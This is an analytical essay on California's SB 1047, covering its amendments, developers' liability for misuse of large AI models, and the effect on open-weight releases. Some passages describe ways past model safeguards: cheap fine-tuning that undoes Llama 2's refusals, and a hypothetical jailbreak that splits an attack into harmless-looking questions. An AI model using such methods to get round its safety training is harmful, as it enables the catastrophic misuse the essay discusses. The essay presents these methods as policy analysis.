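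Wiener probably did not intend this. Calvin's summary presented the $10 million figure as protection for people who fine-tune, and did not mention releasing the original developer. The bill also directed courts to interpret it liberally to serve its purposes, so a judge might have closed the gap, though a defendant's lawyers would surely have raised it.

### Who asked for the changes

Wiener made the 5 June amendments in response to industry groups and developers of open models, and the Assembly committee wrote the 20 June amendments after hearing from the Chamber of Commerce and others. Anthropic had the most visible influence on the August amendments. In July it wrote to Wiener offering to support the bill if he amended it. It argued that the science of AI safety was too young for the state to enforce detailed precautions before anything had gone wrong. It proposed instead that developers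 write their own safety plans, and that a court consider the quality of a developer's plan if a catastrophe followed. Anthropic also asked him to drop the Frontier Model Division and a rule requiring developers to publish uniform prices.

Wiener said he had accepted several but not all of these proposals. The amended bill dropped the Division and the pricing rule, and made the quality of the safety plan one of the four factors for judging reasonable care. But it would still have allowed the Attorney General to seek an injunction before any harm occurred, and required a state agency to issue safety guidance and binding rules for auditors.

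Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, called the August edits "window dressing" that did not address the real problems. He was right if the real problem was that developers had any special duties for a model's misuse, because those duties remained. But the phrase was an unfair description of the changes to the penalties, since the state could no longer have fined a developer millions of dollars for a harmless breach.

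Some supporters thought Wiener had given away too much. Mowshowitz had already complained in June that the bill was weaker, and the August changes cut into its preventive purpose. At the town hall before the June amendments, Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, another sponsor, had said that for some risks it was useless to wait and punish people afterwards. Under the September version, a laboratory that skipped its tests would have faced no fine unless harm followed or was imminent. As Anthropic argued, the threat of a very large damages claim might still have made it careful, but only if companies took seriously a disaster that many of them thought would never happen.

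### What this means for LeCun's complaints

The amendments did not address the main objection in LeCun's own posts. In June he objected to regulating a basic technology instead of its applications, and every version of the bill regulated the technology. The $100 million floor also did not address his warning that start-ups would lose open models.

Some of the arguments LeCun endorsed were about wording that changed. Li's objection to the shutdown requirement fitted the May text well, but by early August, when LeCun posted about her opposition, the requirement had excluded copies outside the developer's control for more than a month. Ng's letter, which LeCun appears to have praised on 12 July, attacked the term "hazardous capability". The Assembly committee had replaced that term with "critical harm" three weeks earlier but kept much the same list of catastrophes, so Ng's point still largely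 applied.

When LeCun adopted the congressional letter in mid-August, the published bill still contained "reasonable assurance", the perjury clause and penalties that did not require harm. All three were removed within days. The complaint that a developer would have to answer for other people's changes to its model applied for longer. The bill set no limit on those changes in May. It included one from June, but the enrolled text still gave the original developer duties for modified copies below that limit.

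## Would a developer have been liable for someone else's misuse?

Under the final text of SB 1047, a developer would have been liable for someone else's misuse of its model only if the developer had broken one of the bill's rules. But several of those rules required the developer to guard against misuse, so after an attack a court would have had to decide whether its precautions had been good enough.

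### What the developer had to do

Section 22603 of the California Legislature's enrolled text required a developer to have protections against theft, misuse and unsafe modification in place before training a model. These had to suit the risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats", meaning highly skilled and well-funded attackers such as a foreign government's hackers. This duty covered the original model and only those copies that the developer controlled. The developer's safety plan had to explain how it would test for dangerous abilities, and how the tests accounted for people who might later modify the model or use it to build another dangerous one.

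Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to test it, put safeguards in place, and take reasonable care that people could trace the model's actions, and any critical harm they led to, back to it. That would have helped investigators after an attack, though a model's writing is hard to trace once a user has edited it.

These duties concerned a developer's own actions, so a company could largely check for itself whether it had met them. Subdivision (c), however, prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and it did not mention care. Suppose a developer tested a model thoroughly, found nothing and released it, and a year later the model turned out to be good at designing pathogens. The Attorney General could have argued that the risk was unreasonable from the start, whatever the developer believed.

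A court would probably have rejected this argument. "Unreasonable risk" comes from negligence law, where courts judge a risk by what a sensible person could have known at the time. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide that favoured the bill, called it an extremely common legal standard. Still, the factors for judging reasonable care applied only where the bill required reasonable care, and the drafters could have removed the doubt by adding those words to the ban.

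### Which harms counted

The bill aimed its safeguards and its ban on release at critical harms, which it defined fairly narrowly. A cyberattack counted only if it hit critical infrastructure and the model either carried it out or gave "precise instructions" for it. An attack would not have counted if the model had only explained in general terms how power stations work, even if the attacker learned something from the explanation.

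The bill also made three exclusions. One covered harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A developer would have had a defence if an attacker learned from its model about a software flaw already listed in a public database. "Elsewhere" meant from something other than a covered model, so a developer could not have excused itself by showing that a rival's equally large model gave the same answer. The exclusion was also limited to information, so it would not have protected the developer of a model that itself broke into a thousand computers, even if the methods were in textbooks.

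Another exclusion applied to models combined with other software. For example, if a hacker used a covered model only to translate the menus of an existing attack program, the harm would not have counted, because the model would have added nothing to the program's ability to do damage.

The last exclusion covered harms that the developer had not caused or materially enabled by creating, storing, using or releasing the model. According to the section-by-section summary, judges would often apply it by asking whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway, which lawyers call "but-for" causation. The enrolled text did not contain that test, and "materially enabled" may be easier to prove. For example, an attacker might have needed six months without the model but only six days with it. Because he would eventually have managed the attack anyway, the developer has a good defence under a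 strict but-for test, but may have none under an ordinary reading of "materially enable".

The bill never defined "materially enable". The nearest idea in California negligence law is the "substantial factor" test, under which a jury asks whether a careless act contributed to the harm in more than a remote or trivial way. If courts had borrowed that test, writing the code that shut down a power station would have counted as substantial, but correcting the grammar of a ransom note would not. Cases in between would have been harder to judge, such as a model that taught an attacker how an unfamiliar control system worked but left him to write the code. Critics who called the bill vague had a point here, although courts have to draw similar lines in ordinary negligence cases.

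### How a court would have judged care

The enrolled text listed four factors for judging a developer's care, including how its safety plan compared with other developers' plans. That comparison would have protected a company that did what its competitors did, but it might also have set a low standard if the whole industry was careless.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thought an earlier version of the bill was too lenient on developers because it held them liable only if they had failed to take the required precautions. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024), he argued that nobody yet knew how to make the models it covered reliably safe, so a developer could take every known precaution and still cause a disaster. It would be extremely hard to prove that the developer's measures were inadequate if nobody had yet thought of better ones. He wanted strict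 liability instead, so that developers would pay for the harm even if they had taken the required precautions.

Ng worried about the opposite. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he imagined a developer that releases a model with safeguards it honestly thinks are reasonable. A few years later, when opinion about AI has changed, an aggressive prosecutor persuades a jury that they were not. Ng called the result a "conviction", which is the wrong term for a civil suit, but his worry is sensible. People who know that a disaster happened tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. Juries are legally supposed to ignore what came out later, and the comparison with other developers would have given them a firmer basis for judgment than hindsight, but a developer could not have been certain that this would work.

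*Setting the Record Straight* explained that the bill required reasonable care because developers could not foresee every harm. That is a fair account of the standard, under which a developer should not have been liable for unforeseeable misuse. The parties would have argued in court about what was foreseeable.

### What the Attorney General could recover

Only the Attorney General could sue a developer under the bill for failing in these duties. From 2026 onward, a developer could face penalties for any violation that killed or injured someone, damaged property, led to theft or posed an imminent threat to public safety, even if it caused no critical harm. The penalties were up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones.

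An event much smaller than a catastrophe could therefore have led to a penalty. Suppose a developer protected its model's weights badly, and a thief stole them and used the model to defraud a shop of $40,000. The developer would have broken its cybersecurity duty, and that failure would have led to a theft. The maximum penalty depended on what the model cost to train, so it could have been hundreds of times the shop's loss, though a court could have set a lower figure.

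Under the bill, a developer would have been liable for a user's fraud only if the developer's own violation caused the harm. If a user wrote a scam email with a well-protected model, the developer would usually have broken no duty.

Weil saw no good reason to base the penalty on training cost. The cost is easy to calculate, but it may have little to do with how dangerous a model is. Under the bill's formula, a dangerous model that cost $110 million to train would have carried a lower maximum penalty than a much safer one that cost $1 billion.

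The enrolled text stated no cap on damages. It did not specify whether the Attorney General could recover the victims' losses or only the state's own, or who would receive the damages, though it assigned the penalties to a particular fund. The section-by-section summary described damages as redress for harms caused by violations, which suggests that the victims' losses could have been recovered. California law allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, so carelessness alone would not have been enough.

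A developer could not have used a contract to pass this liability on. The bill would have voided any licence clause requiring people who downloaded the model to reimburse the developer for damages it owed under the bill, although the licence could still have forbidden misuse. A court could also have held related companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid paying, for example by putting the model in a subsidiary with no money.

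SB 1047 left all other law in force, so the victims of an attack could still have sued a developer for negligence even if it had complied with the bill. They could not have sued under SB 1047 itself, but they might have used a violation of it as evidence in a negligence suit. In California, breaking a safety law can create a presumption of carelessness in a private lawsuit if the law was meant to prevent that kind of harm.

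### One attack, two developers

Suppose a company trains a covered model with $150 million of computing power and releases it. A criminal gets the model to write precise instructions for attacking an electricity grid, which he could not have found elsewhere, and the attack does $600 million of damage. This is a critical harm because the model provided the instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure that did more than $500 million of damage.

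In one version of the story, the developer was careful. Before release, it paid security specialists to try to make the model plan attacks like this, and they sometimes succeeded. It then trained the model to refuse such requests, added a system to detect them, tested everything again and kept the records. Its safety plan was as good as any competitor's, and its staff followed it. The criminal got past these safeguards with a trick no laboratory had seen before, splitting the attack into hundreds of harmless-looking questions.

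The Attorney General could still have sued, and the developer might have spent years and a lot of money defending itself. But the state would have had to prove a violation, and all four factors favour the developer. If the court had found no violation, the developer would have owed nothing under the bill, despite the $600 million of damage. The criminal would have been liable but almost certainly unable to pay, so the victims and their insurers would have borne the loss.

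In the other version, the developer promised the same tests in its safety plan, but its managers cancelled them to meet a launch date. The tests would have shown what the model could do. The developer has failed to follow its own plan, to assess the model and to take reasonable care over safeguards. It has probably also broken the ban on release. For a first violation, the maximum penalty is 10 per cent of $150 million, or $15 million. The damages could reach $600 million, 40 times the penalty. If the managers knew about the danger and ignored it, the court might add punitive damages.

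The penalty could have been larger if each broken duty counted as a separate violation, which the bill left unclear. On the harshest reading, the developer would have committed four violations, one penalized at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power and three at 30 per cent. The total would have been $15 million plus three times $45 million, or $150 million, equal to the full computing cost. But a court might well have treated the whole release as a single violation.

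The result also depends on whether the developer's failure caused the harm. Suppose the managers cancelled the tests, but experts later agree that no test available at the time would have found the problem. The developer would still have broken the rules, and the Attorney General could have asked for an order making it run the tests in future. Recovering the $600 million would have been much harder, because the attack would probably have happened even if the developer had done everything it promised.

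Damages were thus the main financial threat, though a careful developer had a good defence against them. A careless developer might not have been able to pay. A company with $200 million can't pay $600 million, so the last $400 million gives it no extra reason to be careful. To address this, Weil proposed requiring developers of the most dangerous models to carry liability insurance, but the enrolled text did not include that requirement.

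### Ng's electric motor

Ng first made his comparison on 5 June in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter in his newsletter, The Batch (2024). A motor can go into a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law made the manufacturer liable whenever anybody used a motor to do harm, he argued, manufacturers would close or make motors too small to be useful. That might mean fewer bombs, but it would also mean no blenders or dialysis machines. Ng thought AI models were similar, because most of their uses are good and nobody knows how to build one that people can't adapt for harm.

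People could remove an open model's safety training by fine-tuning it, and users kept finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get a closed model to answer requests it is supposed to refuse. Ng concluded from this that no developer could ensure that its model would never contribute to a catastrophe.

LeCun praised Ng's argument in a post on 12 July. The letter he was probably referring to did not include the comparison with motors, but it did repeat the principle behind it, that the law should regulate applications rather than technology. LeCun had held that view for years, so he probably agreed with the comparison too.

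Ng imagined a law that makes a motor's manufacturer liable whenever anyone misuses the motor. That would be an unusually harsh form of strict liability, and SB 1047 did not impose it. Under a negligence standard, selling an ordinary motor to the public is not careless. The bomb maker could have bought a similar motor from many other companies, and the manufacturer had no sensible way to prevent what he did. The manufacturer would win a negligence suit, and so would the careful developer in the electricity grid example.

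The comparison works better if the motor is less ordinary. Suppose a company invents a small motor, finds in its own tests that an amateur can use it to build an accurate missile in an afternoon, and sells it by post to anyone who pays. Few people would think it absurd to sue that company after an attack. Whether a large AI model is more like the ordinary motor or the missile motor depends on how much it adds to what a criminal could already do, which the bill required developers to test.

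Ng's point about safeguards is harder to answer. If users can get round every known safeguard, the only reasonable precaution for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people may be not to release it. A developer could then have lost the right to release a model without having been careless. The bill's supporters accepted that result for truly dangerous models, but a company unsure how dangerous its model was would have had to guess whether reasonable care allowed it to release the model.

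In *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and well-known critic of the AI industry, answered Ng by comparing large models to explosives. He pointed out that explosives also have good and bad uses, and that the law regulates how companies make them, who can buy them and what sellers have to report. But this comparison assumes that large models are as dangerous as explosives, just as Ng's assumes that they are as harmless as motors.

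Marcus also accused Ng of being content to let society pay for disasters costing half a billion dollars. That was a little unfair, since Ng wanted the law to target harmful applications. But criminals rarely have half a billion dollars, so Marcus was right that society would pay in practice.

Ng used the motor comparison again on 29 August, after Wiener had changed the standard to reasonable care. In TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), he added that a computer maker can't guarantee that nobody will use its machines to hack a bank, and that a pencil maker can't guarantee that nobody will write something illegal. He acknowledged that some amendments had made the bill "less bad", mentioning perjury and the dollar thresholds. He did not discuss the change to reasonable care, which mattered most to his comparison because the bill by then did not require anyone to give a guarantee.

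In July Piper raised a similar comparison with Wiener. Some objections to the bill seemed to her to rest on misunderstandings of tort law, such as the complaint that it would be like making engine makers liable for car accidents. "And they are," Wiener replied, if the engine's design contributed to the crash and the maker had been negligent. Suing the maker of a component is therefore not unusual, but his reply does not quite answer Ng, because the motor in Ng's bomb is not faulty. Wiener also made existing law sound more lenient than it is. Earlier in the interview he had said, correctly, that most product liability is strict, so the maker of a defective engine may have to pay even if it was careful.

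Wiener gave a better answer to the wider principle in August, when the law professor Kevin Frazier interviewed him on the Lawfare podcast (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024, *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047*). He agreed that the law should punish people who use AI to do terrible things, but said that if a developer could reasonably make a model less likely to help someone shut down the electricity grid, it should do that too. He called the two kinds of rule "not mutually exclusive". He added that some of those who wanted California to regulate applications were also opposing its bills to do so.

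Frazier then asked how the developer of an open model could give reasonable assurance that a foreign criminal would not misuse it. Wiener replied that he was not a technologist and that Frazier should ask an expert in testing. He mentioned red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and pointed out that companies such as Meta had promised to do this anyway. His answer gave developers little guidance on how much testing would be enough.

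Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues went further in *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, arguing that the threat of liability could only persuade a developer not to release a model if the developer itself thought the risk of catastrophe was too high. That is too strong, because a developer might also hold a model back for fear of a mistaken verdict or years of legal costs. And a company that gives a model away receives only a small part of the benefit to the public but could have to pay for all of the harm, so it might sensibly decide against a release that would have been good for society.

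### Was the liability new?

Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would expose developers to liability. Wiener replied on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He wrote that anyone harmed by a model of any size could already sue its developer. He called the bill's liability "profoundly smaller and more narrow" because only the Attorney General could sue, only over models costing more than $100 million, and only if the developer had neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe had followed.

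Wiener was right about who could sue and which models the bill covered, but wrong that liability required a catastrophe. When he wrote the letter, the bill allowed penalties for any violation, even one that caused no harm. The August amendments brought the text closer to his description, but the Attorney General could still have sought an injunction before any harm occurred, and a penalty after something much less serious than a catastrophe.

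Andreessen Horowitz's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter to Wiener dated 2 August, replied that the bill did create new civil liability. It argued that existing liability was limited because contracts govern most uses of software, and quoted Sheen v. Wells Fargo, a 2022 California Supreme Court decision, on how a contract can bar negligence claims for "pure economic loss". It said the bill would add complicated duties even though there was no agreed way to measure AI safety, as well as large penalties and court orders to shut down or delete a model. Such an order could suddenly leave a start-up without the model its product was built on.

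The point about contracts is weaker than it sounds in the letter. It covers people who have a contract with the developer and have lost only money. If an attack on the grid cuts power to a patient's ventilator and the patient dies, the family probably has no contract with the developer, and a death is not an economic loss.

A related rule would have given the firm a better argument. California courts usually don't let strangers recover purely financial losses in negligence either. After the gas leak at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that local businesses could not recover lost income if they had suffered no injury or property damage. Much of the $600 million in the grid example might be lost income of this kind, which could probably not be recovered in an ordinary negligence suit. The Attorney General might have been able to recover it under SB 1047,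 which allowed "monetary damages" without that restriction. If so, the bill would have increased what a careless developer could owe, perhaps by a lot.

Andreessen Horowitz was also right that the penalties and duties were new. Existing law does not fine a developer for ignoring its own safety plan. Within weeks, the August amendments largely addressed two of the letter's complaints by no longer naming shutdown and deletion as remedies and by limiting the penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. The firm had also complained that competitors could obtain confidential safety reports through public records requests, and the enrolled text exempted safety plans and audit reports from such requests.

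Wiener's comparison of the bill's liability with existing liability also had a flaw that the firm did not point out. Even if the bill's liability was smaller, as he said, the bill would have added it to existing liability, so a developer's total exposure could only have gone up. The increase would have been mostly compliance and legal defense costs for a careful developer, but it could have been hundreds of millions of dollars for a careless one.

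### What existing law already required

Wiener is right that developers could already be sued, but they would not necessarily lose. It is unclear how far ordinary negligence law makes a company responsible for what criminals do with its product.

California courts sometimes hold a defendant responsible for harm caused by a stranger. In the 1970s a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers raced to find him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. In Weirum v. RKO General (1975), the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because its contest had created a foreseeable risk that listeners would drive dangerously. The teenagers were reckless, but they did not intend to kill anyone.

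Liability for someone else's deliberate crime is harder to predict. After a gunman killed eight people in a San Francisco office tower in 1993, victims and their families sued the company that had made two of his guns. The California Supreme Court ruled against them in Merrill v. Navegar in 2001, relying on a state law that protected gun makers. The legislature repealed that law the next year. The case therefore doesn't settle whether the maker of a dangerous product would be liable without such protection, which an AI developer would not have. SB 1047 would have removed some of this uncertainty by stating that developers owed a duty to guard against catastrophic misuse.

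Existing law might be stricter than the bill. Courts impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. Under the usual test, which Weil quoted, an activity qualifies if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful. He argued that training the largest models could meet this test, but admitted that courts might be reluctant to group software with dynamite. If a court agreed with him, the careful developer in the grid example could owe the victims a great deal of money even if it had complied with SB 1047.

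Since 2025, courts have begun to consider lawsuits against chatbot makers, mostly over harm to the users themselves. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of a mother's case against Character.AI go ahead. She blamed its chatbot for the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, before any verdict. The settlement does not bind other courts, and the ruling that the case could continue was not a finding of negligence.

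In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, claiming negligence and defects in ChatGPT's design. Cases like this one support Wiener's point that people can sue AI companies under ordinary law. They are weaker evidence about liability for misuse, because a teenager harmed by a chatbot is in a different position from a criminal who uses one as a tool.

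In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman killed by her son in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, claiming that ChatGPT had reinforced her son's delusions about her. This suit is closer to the cases SB 1047 was written for, because the victim was not the user and another person's violence came between the product and the death, as it would in an attack on a power grid. But the estate claims that the chatbot helped make the son dangerous, whereas in those cases the attacker is already dangerous and the model makes him more capable.

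Legal scholars also disagree about how much to expect from existing law. Frazier argued in 2025 that the norms of AI were still too new for courts to rely on ordinary tort law, and Weil disagreed in *The case for AI liability* (2025). If Frazier was right, developers could not have known in advance what a court would expect of them under the broad existing liability that Wiener repeatedly cited.

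## Would liability have stopped the release of open-weight models?

SB 1047 would not have affected most open-weight models, because few were likely to be large enough for it to cover. For the largest ones, much would have depended on what a model could do once someone removed its safeguards. A developer with a fairly harmless model could have tested it, recorded the results and published the weights. If the tests showed that the model could help with a catastrophic attack, the developer would have struggled to justify publishing it. Developers that could not tell how dangerous their models were would have faced the hardest decision. LeCun's July 2024 claim that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI" was too sweeping, but the bill could have deterred developers from releasing some of the largest models.

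### Safeguards that users can remove

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests late in its training. They train it on many such requests, each paired with a refusal, adjusting its weights until it refuses similar requests too. The knowledge needed to answer often stays in the weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model a little further on examples of answering such requests, and it will start answering them again.

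In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid the safety training of the largest of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, using one graphics processor and less than $200. Afterwards the model refused only about 1 per cent of the harmful requests in their tests. This did not make Llama 2 a catastrophic danger, because it contained little information that would help anyone cause a catastrophe. But the same method would expose any such information in a more capable model.

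A company that keeps its weights private can add protection outside the model, such as a second program that checks requests and flags suspicious accounts. A company that releases its weights could publish such a program with them, but anyone running the model on their own machine could leave it out.

The bill addressed this problem. In the California Legislature's enrolled text, a "post-training modification" included fine-tuning a model, giving it tools or data, and removing its safeguards. The developer's safety plan had to describe in detail how its tests assessed the risks of such changes. The tests could take safeguards into account "as appropriate", but a court would probably have given little weight to refusals that a stranger could remove for $200. So a developer planning to publish its weights would have had to find out what the model could do without its refusals.

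### Three copies of one model

Suppose a company trains a covered model with $200 million of computing power and publishes the weights. A student runs the model unchanged. A hacker spends $200 fine-tuning it so that it stops refusing harmful requests. A software company spends $40 million turning it into a specialist engineering model. Who would have been responsible for each copy under SB 1047?

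The student's copy was a covered model derivative, because Section 22602(f) included unmodified copies. It would still have been one if the student had connected it to the internet or built it into another program. The original developer's main duties for such copies applied before publication. It had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place for the model and its derivatives, and it could not publish the model if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable. After publication, it did not have to shut down the student's copy or protect it from theft, because those duties covered only derivatives the developer controlled.

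Some of the paperwork might have lasted longer for an open model than for a closed one. A developer had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance every year while the model remained "in commercial or public use". The developer of a closed model could end this duty by withdrawing the model, but nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of people have saved. Read strictly, the clause could have required the developer to keep filing for as long as anyone was running a copy. The clause is ambiguous, though, and a lawyer could argue that it covered only copies under the developer's control. The cost of filing would have been minor for a company that had spent $200 million on training.

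LeCun's side worried most about the hacker's copy, and the bill's wording is at its worst here. Because of the apparent drafting mistake in August, Section 22602(f)(3) counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Read literally, this excludes the hacker's $200 copy. The original developer could then have argued that the copy was neither a covered model nor a derivative, so harm done with it was not a "critical harm".

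This reading has odd results. In 2024, 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million, so 3 × 10^25 cost about $30 million, and the clause would have covered only fine-tuning that cost between $10 million and $30 million. That range would have shrunk as computing became cheaper. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his *Guide to SB 1047*, expected 3 × 10^25 operations to cost less than $10 million by January 2027. Unless the state then raised the number of operations, the clause would have covered nothing. Courts generally try to avoid interpretations that leave part of a law without effect.

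Lawyers and supporters of the bill usually read the rule as having no gap. The law firm Pillsbury listed fine-tuned covered models among the derivatives and mentioned no minimum cost. Foley & Lardner (2024), another firm, described the July version, in which every copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations was a derivative, whatever the fine-tuning cost. The June text that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed had no cost condition either. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which covered the amended bill, defined a derivative simply as a copy or modified version. Mowshowitz wrote that the original developer was responsible for any fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million.

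A cautious company would have followed the usual reading rather than rely on a drafting mistake when the damages could exceed $500 million. The mistake might not have helped the company much anyway. Section 22602(f) separately included any copy "combined with other software", and a hacker would probably have run the altered model inside another program. The Attorney General could also have argued that the developer's original model had materially enabled the attack, because the developer had published it in a form that anyone could cheaply alter. The safety plan still had to address later modifications, whatever the bill called the modified copy.

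At 2024 prices, the software company's $40 million would have bought about 4 × 10^25 operations, which is above both thresholds. Its copy would therefore have been a new covered model with the software company as its developer, as the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Navigating California's SB 1047* also explained. The original developer's duties for derivatives would not have extended to the copy. Before training its own model, however, the original developer would still have had to consider whether other people could use that model to create another dangerous one.

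A criminal who wants a model to stop refusing requests can fine-tune it for $200, and so has no reason to spend $40 million. The transfer of responsibility would therefore have protected the original developer against what large, identifiable companies did with its weights, but not against what such a criminal did with them.

### Why publishing might have become too risky

In July 2024, Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who writes Understanding AI, made a more careful case than LeCun's. He acknowledged that Wiener had narrowed the bill and that some critics were attacking provisions that no longer existed. He pointed out that the bill would not have covered Llama 3.1, which Meta had just released. Its largest version had taken 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the threshold. But Lee thought Meta's next generation of models could easily exceed it.

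Lee then considered how Meta's lawyers would interpret the rule on derivatives. Meta had trained Llama to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks and bombs, but it could not stop someone else from undoing that training. If Meta had to give assurances about altered copies, it might be able to comply only by not releasing the model. Courts might read the law more mildly, but Lee expected a big company's lawyers to plan for the harsher interpretation. He foresaw a market with powerful closed models and much weaker open ones.

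Lee was also unsure whether a court would consider a model's benefits if Meta were sued after an attack. People can turn a truck into a bomb with fertiliser and diesel fuel, but nobody would ban trucks, because they are so useful. Similarly, a model that helps a few attackers may help many more defenders to find and fix weaknesses. The change to reasonable care in August improved Meta's position, because courts can weigh an activity's usefulness against its dangers when deciding what is reasonable. But after a deadly blackout, a jury might still give little weight to the model's benefits to strangers.

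The effect of liability would have depended on the size of the risk. Suppose a company thinks there is a 1 in 200 chance that criminals will use its published model in a $2 billion attack, and a 1 in 4 chance that a court would then blame the company. Its expected damages are $2 billion × 1/200 × 1/4, or $2.5 million, which is small compared with a training cost of $200 million. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 10, expected damages rise to $50 million. On these invented figures, liability discourages the riskier release far more than the safer one, as the bill's supporters intended.

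That comfort is limited, because directors do not look only at averages. A small chance of losing $2 billion may worry them more than a certain cost of $2.5 million. They could also keep the weights and sell access to the model, so the legal risk has to be weighed against what the company gains by publishing instead of selling access, not against the model's whole value. If that gain is small, a modest risk could be enough to persuade them not to publish.

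Meta itself made the argument about liability in late June 2024. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He complained that there were no agreed benchmarks for the safety tests the bill required. *Big Tech and the little guy* (Korte and Gardiner, 2024) reported his view that developers would in effect be liable for situations they were not equipped to prevent, and that this would discourage companies from keeping their technology open.

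Meta was lobbying against a bill that would have bound it, so it had reason to exaggerate. It was also the company whose decisions mattered most to this dispute. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that people had downloaded Llama more than 300 million times by August. Sherman's letter is decent evidence that Meta's lawyers had noticed the risk. But he warned only that the bill would discourage open release, a weaker claim than LeCun's that does not commit Meta to anything.

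Organisations with a different stake made similar complaints. On 8 August, Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, wrote to Wiener with Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a non-profit group that trains open models. They compared the developer of an open model to the maker of a word processor, who cannot promise that nobody will write a ransom note with it. The comparison is weak because the harm from a ransom note is far below the bill's threshold, and a criminal could write one by hand. Their objection about testing was stronger, because the July text required a developer to identify tests that would give "reasonable assurance" about derivatives, including copies nobody had made yet.

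The August amendments relaxed that requirement, so that the developer had to take reasonable care in choosing and running its tests. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) welcomed many of the changes but still expected the bill to harm open source. Mozilla objected that a state board would oversee the computing thresholds but have no duty to update them as AI proved safe. This was only partly right, because the enrolled text required yearly updates from 2027, meant to keep the bill focused on models that posed a significant risk. However, it left the state to judge when a kind of model had proved safe enough to drop from the bill's coverage.

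The members of Congress whose letter LeCun adopted in August thought it "unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what end users do", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). They also argued, on privacy grounds, that developers could hardly certify outcomes without intruding on users' rights. To know what people were doing with its weights, a developer would have to build in some kind of surveillance, which would defeat much of the purpose of open release. But the bill did not require developers to control users completely or to monitor copies they had given away.

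Some opponents kept using this passage after the bill was amended. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) quoted it on 27 August in a letter from eight organisations. The letter described the amended bill as requiring developers to "provide 'reasonable care' that their models won't create harm". This wording confuses the old standard with the new one, which did not require developers to promise a result.

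In a letter to Wiener of 7 August, Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote that the bill would hold the original developer liable for other people's misuse, and predicted that "the natural response from developers" would be to stop releasing open models (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She cited a July report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, which recommended watching for new risks but not restricting open weights for the time being. The report was good evidence about the models of 2024, but SB 1047 applied to larger ones that did not exist yet.

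Lofgren also gave an example of a company withholding a model for legal reasons. Meta had just decided not to release an advanced version of Llama, which could handle images as well as text, in the European Union. This shows that Meta would hold back a model over legal objections, but not that liability for misuse was the reason, since its dispute with European regulators was largely about using people's data for training. Meta later published the weights for the rest of the world, with a licence that excluded companies and individuals based in the EU.

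Leaving out California in the same way would have been much harder. The bill applied to companies doing business in the state, wherever they trained their models, and Meta has its headquarters there. In their letter of 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats Lofgren and Anna Eshoo argued that people could still publish models elsewhere and that Californians would download them. That is true of foreign developers with no business in California, which weakens the claim that the bill would have kept dangerous models away from criminals. It also means American companies would have faced a burden that some of their competitors did not. Lofgren and Eshoo acknowledged that the amendments had improved the bill, but still expected it to push developers towards closed models.

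### What the bill's defenders answered

Wiener had tried to reassure open-source developers before most of these objections appeared. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), dated 20 May, he wrote that open source was "largely protected" and that almost all open-source developers would face no requirements. He added that the shutdown rule would stop applying to a model once its developer had published it, which he thought made the rule friendlier to open developers than to closed ones. The bill did not clearly contain that exception until June, so he was describing what he wanted it to do.

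Wiener's letter also said that a developer would have met its obligations if testing found no extremely hazardous abilities. Otherwise, it would have to add reasonable safeguards. He doubted that even the next generation of models would have such abilities. This answers the claim that the bill would end open source in general, but he did not explain what a reasonable safeguard would be for weights that anyone can retrain.

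In July, Piper told Wiener that nobody wants a company to release an extremely dangerous model, but that fear of liability might make companies "way too conservative" with other models. Wiener replied that developers no longer had to shut down copies outside their possession, and that a significantly changed model would effectively become a new one, for which the original developer was not liable. Transformer reported that he had said much the same at a town hall before the June amendments.

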